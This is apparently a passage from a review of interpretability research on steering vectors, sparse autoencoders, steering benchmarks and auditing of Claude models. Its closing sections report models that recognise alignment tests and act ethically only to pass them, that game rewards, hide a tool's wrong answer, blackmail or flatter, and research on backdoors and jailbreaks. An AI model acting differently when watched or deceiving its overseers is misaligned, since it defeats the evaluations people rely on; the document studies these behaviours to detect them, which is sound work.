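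Hewitt anticipated this objection and disagrees that vectors from averages or SAEs are more natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also odd, and may not resemble any activation the model produces. Trained vectors also steer better and damage the quality of the text less. Hewitt accepts that a formal definition of naturalness might exclude the counterexamples, and invites anyone who thinks the distinction is critical to propose one and show that it does.

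I would put more weight on one half of this reply than on the other.

The point about averages is fair, but steering well is no evidence that a vector is natural to the model, because it can work by exploiting something the model doesn't normally do. The experiments refute the common inference that a vector which produces a behaviour must be how the model represents it. They are weaker evidence about the features themselves, which fits Hewitt's concession that some directions may be truly linear.

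Many vectors can produce one behaviour, so the inference also fails in the other direction. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* reports 1,558 mutually perpendicular vectors that make the small chat model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write code, even in reply to a question about building a bomb. The model's residual stream has only 2,048 dimensions. A single code direction $d$ could still explain the result if each vector contained a little of it. The squared cosines between $d$ and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so a typical cosine here could be at most $1/\sqrt{1558}$, or about 0.025. The vectors would then have to be about 40 times as long as a vector along $d$ to move the activations equally far in that direction. It seems at least as likely that the vectors produce the same behaviour in several separate ways.

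*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large families of vectors at one layer have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. For example, if $v$ works and later layers barely respond to some direction $n$, then $v + n$ works too, and we can't tell from the outputs which of them the model uses.

Some behaviours come closer to having one direction than others. A difference of means computed from paired texts is the average of the activation differences between the texts in each pair. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when these differences point in similar directions and when the two groups of activations are well separated. These results are a reason to measure linearity for each behaviour before relying on it. However, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis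 for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports that two vectors at similar angles to the target direction can differ in how well they steer. It explains that because concepts overlap, the part of a vector perpendicular to the target direction also matters, and whether that part helps or hinders steering depends on the input.

### Steering along a curve

Weekdays offer a cleaner test, because the shape of the feature is known. Place the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 51.4° apart. Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, or 154.3°. The midpoint of the straight line between them is at a distance from the centre of

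$$\cos(154.3^\circ/2) \approx 0.22.$$

The point's angle is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but the point is so close to the centre that it barely represents any day. Its dot product with each of the Tuesday and Wednesday directions is only 0.20, whereas the point for Tuesday would have a dot product of 1 with the Tuesday direction.

The line also covers the angles very unevenly. A quarter of the way along, the point has turned only 12° from Monday. Between 40% and 60% of the way, it turns by about 82°, passing both Tuesday and Wednesday at less than a third of the normal radius. As an activation moves slowly along this line, the model's answer might therefore stay on Monday, become unclear and then jump to Thursday. The problem almost disappears for neighbouring days, since the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday has a radius of 0.90.

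In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether concepts are directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?". At layer 28, they averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, reduced the averages to 64 dimensions, and fitted a smooth curve through them. In *manifold steering*, they replaced the model's activation with successive points along this curve, and for comparison they used points on the straight line between the same two ends. Each path had 50 points, and they averaged the effects over 16 prompts.

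Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows an example in which the straight path also made the model predict tokens that aren't days.

To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, through the probability distributions that the model gives without any steering. The distance between a steered distribution $p$ and a point $q$ on that curve is

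$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i},$$

which is zero when the two are identical. They took the distance to the nearest point on the curve and added it up along the path. They also ran the experiment in reverse, by searching for activations that would move the output along its natural curve, and checked whether the resulting path followed the curve of activations. The last two columns give the share of variance explained in that check, with the straight line as a baseline.

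| Task | Unnaturalness, curved path | Unnaturalness, straight path | Match to activation curve, reverse search | Match, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve produces the days in order partly because of how the curve was built. The path from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so writing those activations into the model should produce Tuesday and Wednesday. The reverse search is better evidence because it starts from the outputs. But it covered only 32 dimensions taken from the space used to fit the activation curve, and the comparison ignored any movement outside the directions in which that curve extends.

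Two further experiments are harder to explain by familiar word order. In one, researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5×5 grid and showed the model a long random walk on the grid. The model's activations formed a curved sheet that reflected the grid, and moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the row of the predicted word with little effect on its column. In the other, a small network predicted video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve formed by the network's activations moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight path produced blurred or ambiguous cars.

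Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that steering should aim to find the right geometry instead of the right direction. Their evidence supports this well for intermediate values, but the curved and straight paths end at exactly the same activation, so an operator who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" gains nothing from the curve. Olah's form of the linear hypothesis also doesn't include the claim that halfway between Monday and Thursday should mean Tuesday or Wednesday, so these results count against careless use of the hypothesis more than against the hypothesis itself.

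Researchers using the method must also know the order of the values in advance. In these language tasks, the concept is the model's next word. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal, flattery and persuasion to future work, and it isn't clear that such behaviours have a simple curve for steering to follow.

### Edits that work for the wrong reason

We can partly answer Hewitt's challenge by checking whether an edit moves an activation outside the region where natural activations occur. Adding a long vector usually does, if only because it changes the activation's length. Some methods therefore rotate the activation towards the steering vector and keep its length fixed. According to *a geometric account of activation steering through angle*, the work behind these methods did not sufficiently test whether they are better because they keep the length exactly constant.

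*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) measures how far a model's activation moves between a prompt containing correct worked examples and a shuffled version of that prompt. It then steers the shuffled prompt with a vector of that size and, separately, copies in the activation from the correct prompt. If the copied activation works but the vector works only at several times that size, the vector may work differently from the model's own change in activation.

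An edit of natural size can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 how swapping values along a direction can change an answer through a pathway that is normally dormant. In their toy network, an input $x$ produces three hidden activations, and the output is the input again:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first neuron tracks $x$ but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output but is zero for every input, so only the third carries $x$ to the output. The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ leaves out the third neuron. Yet if we run the network on $x = 1$ and replace the component along this direction with its value from a run on $x = 5$, the activations change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output changes from 1 to 5, as it would if the direction held $x$.

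The edit carries the difference between the two inputs from the first neuron into the second, which feeds the output. Removing the direction is also misleading. Setting its component to zero makes the activations $(0.5,-0.5,1)$ and the output 0, which again looks as if the network had lost $x$. Two signs of the problem are that the second neuron takes values it never has in normal use, and that swapping either neuron alone doesn't change the output.

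Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and reported cases in GPT-2 small. When they removed the part of a successful direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, most of the direction's effect disappeared. Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024 that the definition was too broad, because intuitively correct explanations could also count as illusions, and that the cases in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The objection to the definition has merit, because a model may write a feature across several neurons and later read only some of them, so a genuine direction can contain a part that the matrix maps to zero. The disagreement is about how often the illusion occurs in practice, not about the arithmetic of the toy network.

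The same toy network suggests a formal sense in which some vectors are more natural than others. The difference of means between runs with large and small $x$ points along $(1,0,1)$. The second neuron is zero in every run, so this vector has no component along it, and neither does a probe with a penalty on large weights. But the gradient of the output is $(0,2,1)$, so a vector trained only for its effect pushes twice as hard on the second neuron as on the third, the only one that contributes to the output in these runs. This may be part of why trained vectors steer so well. The distinction also makes the Othello result more convincing, because Nanda and colleagues chose their directions for reading the board and only afterwards tested whether they could change it.

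Few directions in a real model are completely inactive, so dormancy is a matter of degree. Even a difference of means, if multiplied by a large enough number, can push activations to values that no text produces. Repeating the training with the vectors limited to directions in which activations normally vary, and to lengths they normally have, would be a direct way to settle the argument over Hewitt's vectors. If one vector could still steer four tasks under those limits, the objection about naturalness would be much weaker.

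## Benchmarks of reading and steering

Someone who only wants to flag harmful requests or make a chatbot more cheerful may not care whether a vector is natural to the model. They can compare methods by scoring each one on the same task. Researchers began to do this systematically in 2025, and SAEs did badly in the first comparisons. Reading and steering need separate scores, because a method can be among the best at one and among the worst at the other.

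### Latents as probes

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They could still make a better probe by narrowing the choice of directions. With 20 labelled examples and the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B's residual stream, infinitely many directions separate the examples perfectly, and most of them will do poorly on new text. A probe limited to a few latents is less likely to pick one of these poor directions, provided that some of the latents match the property.

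Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. They picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a probe on those. They compared it with ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression (the standard probe), nearest neighbours and a small neural network. To create conditions in which latents ought to help, they cut the number of training examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, flipped some of the labels, or tested on texts unlike the training texts.

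SAE probes won on some datasets, but with this many datasets and methods, any method will win somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation examples to choose the best method for each dataset, first from the ordinary classifiers alone and then with SAE probes included. Adding SAE probes brought no consistent improvement. The researchers also got similar results without SAEs when spotting bad labels and accidental correlations in a dataset, a use for which SAEs had at first looked promising.

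In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The hard part of the test used jailbreaks (requests rewritten to get past a model's safeguards) that differed from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on these jailbreaks. No single latent could fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents fit them and handled new examples of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

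The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. That probe also did worse on unfamiliar requests, although it could use every direction in the reconstruction. The SAE had therefore lost some of the information about harmful intent, and a better choice of latents could not have recovered it. The team afterwards gave SAE research a lower priority, as part of a wider change of strategy that it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

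Both studies start from a property that someone has already named and labelled. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains the results. A probe trained on labels for harmful intent has an advantage over a dictionary trained without them. The dictionary is more useful to someone who has no labels yet and wants suggestions, for instance about what distinguishes popular headlines from unpopular ones. The researchers who studied character counting used their dictionary this way.

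The distinction fits the evidence well, but it assigns SAEs to finding unknown concepts, which is much harder to score because nobody knows how many there are. Disagreement between seeds is also a bigger problem for this task than for a probe, which needs only a few good latents.

### AxBench and its three-part score

Wu and Arora (2025) introduced AxBench, which scores detection and steering on the same concepts. They took concepts in sets of 500 from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. They tested methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and gave those that needed training fewer than 150 labelled examples per concept.

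In the steering test, the model receives an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, while the method pushes it towards an unrelated concept, such as baseball. Another language model then gives the response 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three questions: whether it includes the concept ($c$), whether it follows the instruction ($i$) and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

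$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives some examples of this scoring. With a latent for alcohol turned up, a model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the reader to drink responsibly. The response got 2 points for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. With a latent for China turned up, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response got full marks for the concept but zero overall, because it ignored the instruction. An unsteered model also scores zero, because it never mentions the concept. A good score therefore requires steering that is strong enough to bring in the concept but not so strong that it ruins the answer.

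Prompting the model to work the concept into its response was the best steering method, with an average score of about 0.89 out of 2. Fine-tuning with LoRA scored about 0.62. Wu and Arora's own method, ReFT-r1, which trains one vector per concept, scored about 0.54. The difference of means scored about 0.24 and SAE latents about 0.17. Since adding a single vector can get fairly close to fine-tuning, linear steering itself doesn't explain the latents' low score.

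The methods ranked quite differently on detection, which AxBench measures as the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it. The difference of means and ordinary probes both scored about 0.94, and SAE latents about 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5. The same probes scored only about 0.10 when used as steering vectors. Wu and Arora also ignored the automatic labels and used whichever latent best detected the concept in the training examples. This raised the SAE's detection score to about 0.92 but did not improve its steering score, so wrong labels seem to explain most of the SAE's poor detection but not its poor steering.

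Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure how well researchers understand a model's internals, but it is irrelevant to a developer choosing a tool.

### Picking better latents

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that SAEs steer better than AxBench suggested if one chooses the latents properly. They collected posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent of a Gemma Scope SAE, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it fires, and treated a share above some threshold as a prediction that the post has a given tag. They scored the match between latent and tag with

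$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + k\,FP + FN}, \qquad k = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)},$$

where $TP$ counts correct predictions, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses. The tag's share of all posts is $\pi$, and the researchers set $\pi_0$ to 0.001.

For a tag on 1% of posts, $k$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts as much as ten misses. Suppose 100 posts have the tag. A latent that finds 60 of them with two false alarms scores 0.67, and one that finds 90 with 30 false alarms scores 0.37. With the usual formula, $k = 1$, the second latent would score higher, at 0.82 to the first's 0.74. Jørgensen and Hansen think the strict version works because users don't tag secondary topics. A post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without having the tag, so the method does better if it relies on posts that mention a topic repeatedly.

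They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that scored low on a quick estimate of steering ability, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They chose each latent's steering strength from 20 values, whereas by their account AxBench had used one value for all latents.

On Gemma-2-9B, latents from several forums then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They still did worse than prompting overall, but nearly matched it on the concept part of the score. Sparser SAEs did no better than denser ones. The researchers failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its public SAEs.

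The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen used tags for which they had found a well-matched latent. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have improved as well. Running LoRA on the same tags would show whether it does. Their results establish that a good number of latents steer much better than AxBench's average. They don't establish how often the dictionary has a suitable latent for a concept chosen in advance, which is what someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept wants to know.

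### Steering with many latents at once

Other researchers combine many latents instead of looking for a single one. They typically run the SAE on texts with and without the desired behaviour, score each latent by how much its activity differs between the two sets, keep the top $k$ latents, and add up their directions, weighted by their average activations.

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (August 2026) showed that the top $k$ latents are not the best choice. Keeping more latents raised the success rate at first, but then it levelled off or fell. In a second test, they kept the top 50 latents, drew another 50 at random from the next hundred, and repeated this 32 times. Some of these mixtures steered better than the top 100.

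They suspect feature splitting. If an SAE has split "negative sentiment" into several similar latents, some will rank high and others low, though all push the model the same way. Their method, NIFS, takes the highest-ranked latents and adds lower-ranked latents with the most similar directions, at reduced strength. It improved all four selection rules they tried, on both models and all three tasks, but the median gain was only 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was in making Llama-2-7B less toxic, where the score rose from 80.8% to 85.3%.

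Even without the study's new method, NIFS, the baseline SAE-based vectors beat a plain difference of means in 20 of 24 comparisons, the reverse of the order in AxBench. On Llama-2-7B's sentiment task, the plain vector succeeded 45% of the time and the best SAE-based one 66%. The SAE-based vectors are also differences of means, but computed from latents and then filtered. The result suggests that a dictionary is good at separating the useful part of such a difference from the rest. It gives little support to the idea that individual latents correspond to concepts, since the tests combined a hundred or more latents. Liu and colleagues did not compare these methods with prompting.

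Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, scores latents by how often they fire. If a latent fires with probability $p_A$ in the target texts and $p_B$ in the texts one starts from, its score is

$$j = H\!\left(\tfrac{p_A+p_B}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p_A) - \tfrac12 H(p_B),$$

where $H(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability $p$. This measures how much a single observation of the latent reveals about which set a text came from. A latent that goes from 1% to 11% scores 0.037 bits, and one that goes from 45% to 55% scores 0.007, although both differences are ten points. Morise's method then estimates how adding a direction would change the firing rates of the whole dictionary. It adds latents one by one to bring those rates closer to the target, and rejects any that would take the text too far from ordinary language.

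The task was to steer Llama 3.1 8B to ask a particular type of question about a topic, such as one about causes or alternatives, when the prompt asked for a question without specifying the type. At the best steering strength, the model asked the intended type more than 90% of the time for four of the seven types. The method beat an earlier SAE-based method on six types and beat an instruction in the prompt on most types.

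That last result is unusual, and the set-up may have contributed to it. Morise built the vectors from at least 10,000 example questions of each type, after the language model Qwen3.6-27B had filtered out those that didn't fit. The same model then judged the steered questions, so the vectors could have captured Qwen's criteria for a question about "scope", which a short instruction might not convey.

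### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

All the successful SAE methods above need a trained SAE and labelled texts for choosing its latents. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested how well detection and steering work without either. They searched a model's MLP neurons for ones that matched a concept, using the passages that activate each neuron most, an automated description of it, and the words that the J-lens associates with its output vector. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neuron. They then used the neuron's activation to detect the concept and its output vector to steer the model.

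These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This agrees with the results for SAEs. When labels exist, training a classifier on them nearly always works better for detection than picking an existing neuron or SAE feature.

In steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods, which is more surprising given AxBench's results. One likely reason is that Shone and Dunlap considered what a neuron writes as well as when it fires. The automatic labels in AxBench describe only the texts that activate a latent, so someone relying on such labels alone would miss neurons like the one that adds "John".

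*ExpertLens* (2026) starts with neurons that a steering method has picked out for concepts such as "cat" and examines whether a person can interpret them. The concept representations derived from these neurons were stable across models and datasets and closely matched how people relate the same concepts. At least some neurons are therefore useful for both reading and steering.

### Why a good reader can steer badly

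A small example shows how the best direction for reading can be wrong for steering. Suppose two entries of an activation are

$$x = (s + n,\; n),$$

where $s$ is the strength of the property we care about, say anger, and $n$ is something unrelated, say formality. The probe $w = (1, -1)$ reads anger perfectly, because $w\cdot x = s$. The second entry is there only to cancel the formality. Now steer by adding $\alpha w$. The activation becomes $(s+n+\alpha,\; n-\alpha)$, which is what the model would have produced if anger had risen by $2\alpha$ and formality had fallen by $\alpha$. The steered text would be angrier and also less formal. To change anger alone, one has to add a multiple of $(1, 0)$.

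The difference of means between angry and calm texts points along $(1, 0)$, as long as both groups are equally formal. This direction is worse for reading than $w$, because it picks up $s+n$. The probes in AxBench may have steered so badly partly because the best direction for reading is not the best one for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly argue, citing earlier work on brain imaging by Haufe and others, that steering with SAEs should use the decoder directions, not the encoder directions.

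*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether steering could switch off backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Anthropic had earlier reported that a probe built from a few simple questions could detect when models of this kind were about to misbehave. Harabor and colleagues found that steering along such a probe's direction worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who needs this protection won't know the trigger.

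Steering along the right direction may still have little effect if later parts of the model don't use it for the task. In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic described two transcoder latents that both fire on the word "green" and directly raise the scores of green-related words. When asked for the colour of grass, the model answered "Green". Suppressing one latent changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did not change it. The second latent feeds later latents for colour codes in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex code of green, suppressing this latent changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

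They tried to predict such differences from the later latents that each latent influences. To discount interference weights, they weighted each connection by how often the two latents are active together. They then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. Only one latent in each group could change the model's answer to a given prompt, and they had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the right latent always came first, and random ranking gives 0.5. With only the texts that activate each latent, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the downstream latents improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words that each latent directly promotes improved it to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and the gain is modest. The score of 0.457 may matter more than the gain, because most labels are based on the texts that activate a latent.

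Two studies from 2025 found the same gap in ordinary SAEs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov scored each latent on how well it captures patterns in the input and on how predictably it affects the output. Few latents scored highly on both, and removing those with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times better. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared 90 SAEs and found a rank correlation of about 0.3 between interpretability and steering, which means that in a random pair, the more interpretable SAE would steer better about 65% of the time.

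Jørgensen and Hansen's results don't quite fit this account. When they dropped their estimate of steering ability and chose latents only by which posts activate them, steering got only slightly worse. Perhaps a latent that stays active throughout a post about baseball is more likely to affect what the model writes than one that fires on a single word.

### Judges, strengths and controls

Language models do most of the grading in these steering benchmarks, and they make mistakes. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model towards Spain, it wrote a comment in Spanish inside computer code, but the judge gave it no points for the concept. The judge also gave none when steering with a latent for cavalry put a horse into an answer about a chicken. In a small trial, Danish students marked somewhat more generously than the judge, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method. These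 errors could still be unfair to latents, because a prompt that asks for Spain usually makes the model write the word "Spain", while steering through activations often produces something associated with it.

The choice of steering strength can matter as much as the choice of method, because the overall score drops to zero at both extremes. Jørgensen and Hansen chose each latent's strength on some instructions and scored it on others, which is sound. Morise tested a range of strengths on the same 200 topics and reports the best result. This inflates the scores of methods with an adjustable strength, but not the score of prompting, which has none.

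Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the harm that steering does to a model's written answers. A model can still choose from a list of options when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph.

Poor dictionaries can score well on reading benchmarks, as the tests with frozen SAEs showed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* checks benchmarks for this problem using SAEs of known quality. A benchmark that fails this check can't rank the SAEs that people use in practice.

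### Useful or true

Even if SAEs lost to probes on every reading task, the superposition account could still be right. Probes also beat every SAE on the *SynthSAEBench* data, where that account holds by construction. Losing to a prompt is even weaker evidence against the account, because prompting draws on everything the model has learned about following instructions, and it would keep that advantage even over a perfect list of the model's features.

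A high score on these benchmarks is also weak evidence that a method has found the network's features. Hewitt's trained vectors steer well but violate conditions that a feature's direction should meet. A combination of several hundred latents can approximate almost any useful vector, so its success tells us little about any individual latent. The benchmarks also leave out half of the candidate units. AxBench doesn't test parameter components, and it can't test a feature manifold as a single vector because a manifold doesn't have one.

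Some results other than the rankings bear on which units are real. If a unit is part of how the model works, someone who has seen only the texts that activate it should be able to predict the effect of turning it up. Jørgensen and Hansen's latents passed this test when the researchers chose them without looking at their effects, at least for the best-matched tags on one model. Shone and Dunlap's neurons are harder to judge by this test because the researchers already considered what each neuron writes when selecting them. Random directions chosen by the same procedure would be a useful control here too.

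## Use in auditing deployed models

Someone auditing a new model before release often has only a strange transcript and a vague idea of what caused it, whereas a benchmark provides a named concept and a way to score the answer. Most detailed public accounts of these audits come from Anthropic and concern its own Claude models.

### A model that recognised its tests

In 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. The score was therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave outside the tests.

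Anthropic's interpretability team looked for the model's representation of being tested. Nanda describes their simple method in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team took the difference in activations between a prompt like "you're in a test" and one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted that vector while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The team concluded that the perfect score had depended on the model recognising the tests.

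The 8% is not an estimate of how the model behaves with real users. Steering suppressed the recognition only partly, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because a steering vector made from two prompts can capture other differences between them, and a large enough push can disturb a model's behaviour by itself. Steering with unrelated vectors of the same length is the natural check for that disturbance. The experiment still gave the auditors good reason not to trust the zero, which was the main thing they needed to know.

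Subtracting a vector for test recognition did not require a dictionary of features, and Nanda says the field's long effort at near-complete reverse-engineering contributed essentially nothing to it. But the method only helps someone who already suspects that the model recognizes when it is being tested.

### Vectors for 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied a similar method to the same model on a larger scale. They listed 171 words for emotions and had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the residual stream over each story from its 50th token onwards, and then over all the stories for one emotion. The vector for emotion $e$ is

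$$v_e = \bar x_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar x_{e'},$$

where $\bar x_e$ is that average. They also removed the directions that accounted for half the variance in emotionally neutral transcripts, because these picked up things unrelated to emotion.

The vectors respond to situations as well as to emotional words. When the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, from safe to dangerous, the readings changed.

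To test steering, the researchers made the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They then added an emotion vector at the tokens that named half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity whose rating changes by $\Delta$ beats a formerly equal one with probability

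$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}},$$

which is 77% for "blissful" and 15% for "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's reading had tracked the model's preferences beforehand. In AxBench the best directions for reading were poor for steering, so this agreement is worth noting. The push was large, though, at half the length of a typical activation in each of several layers.

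Sofroniew and colleagues report that a model's emotion vectors influence how often it resorts to blackmail, flatters users or games its tasks. They stress that this doesn't imply the model feels anything. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at the current token rather than a lasting mood of the assistant, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the "desperate" vector was highly active would also react to desperate characters in a story. The 171 vectors are not a natural inventory of units either, since the researchers expect the same method to work for concepts like hunger.

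### Turning an activation into text and back

Both of those studies started from concepts that people had chosen. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool designed to work without a chosen concept or a fixed dictionary. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) encodes an activation and then reconstructs it, but its intermediate representation is a passage of ordinary text.

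It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives one activation $h$, inserted in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* sees only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. Together they minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h),$$

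where AV is the verbaliser, AR the reconstructor, and $h$ has been rescaled to length one. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the original model on ordinary text and collect a batch of activations.
2. Have the verbaliser write explanations of each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each explanation into a vector, and measure its squared distance from the original.
4. Adjust the reconstructor by gradient descent to reduce that distance. Adjust the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that led to a smaller distance.

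This loss doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts, and added a KL penalty during the main training. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variance, and those of the finished NLAs accounted for 60–80%. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French before reconstruction. The results were only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

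### Cases from Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript with a Russian reply, the explanations referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian reply. Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, the language of the eventual reply appeared in the explanations long before the reply did, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

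This is the most convincing of the cases, because the faulty examples were there whether or not the explanations described the model's state correctly.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how learned dictionary features influence an output, and found features for numbers ending in 91 already active on the original question. Some explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers reasonably took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive, though the graph doesn't test that interpretation.

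Researchers can also use NLAs to steer a model. They edit an explanation, pass the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the two vectors to the activation. They tried this on a prompt that stated a reward for even numbers and then asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at a single token, the model gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector instead. The edit named no numbers, so it can't have worked by promoting particular answers. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. A similar edit, meant to make a couplet end in "mouse" instead of "rabbit", worked about half the time.

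### Measuring unspoken suspicion

The researchers also used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as positive if the NLA's explanation of any of them referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% on ordinary conversations from users who had allowed training on their data.

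No one can check the measured rates of test recognition against the true rates, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measured rates change as expected. Making test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same in all eleven evaluations they rewrote. In all six evaluations where they tried steering, the rate rose when they steered the model towards test recognition and fell when they steered it away.

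These checks support using the measure for comparisons, which is all that the researchers recommend. The absolute percentages mean little, because they depend on the number of tokens sampled. If one explanation in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, independently of the others, the share of transcripts with at least one mistake would be

$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 4.9\%.$$

By the same arithmetic, a rate of 16% would result if only about one explanation in 290 mentioned a test. The rate on ordinary conversations is low, so a constant error of that size is unlikely. But the verbaliser is a full language model, and it might infer "test" from an activation that represents only an exam-like question. On the blackmail test, the measure instead found suspicion less often than the model openly stated it, possibly because fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

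### Invented explanations

NLA explanations contain many false statements about the text, and training did not make these statements less frequent. For a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention.
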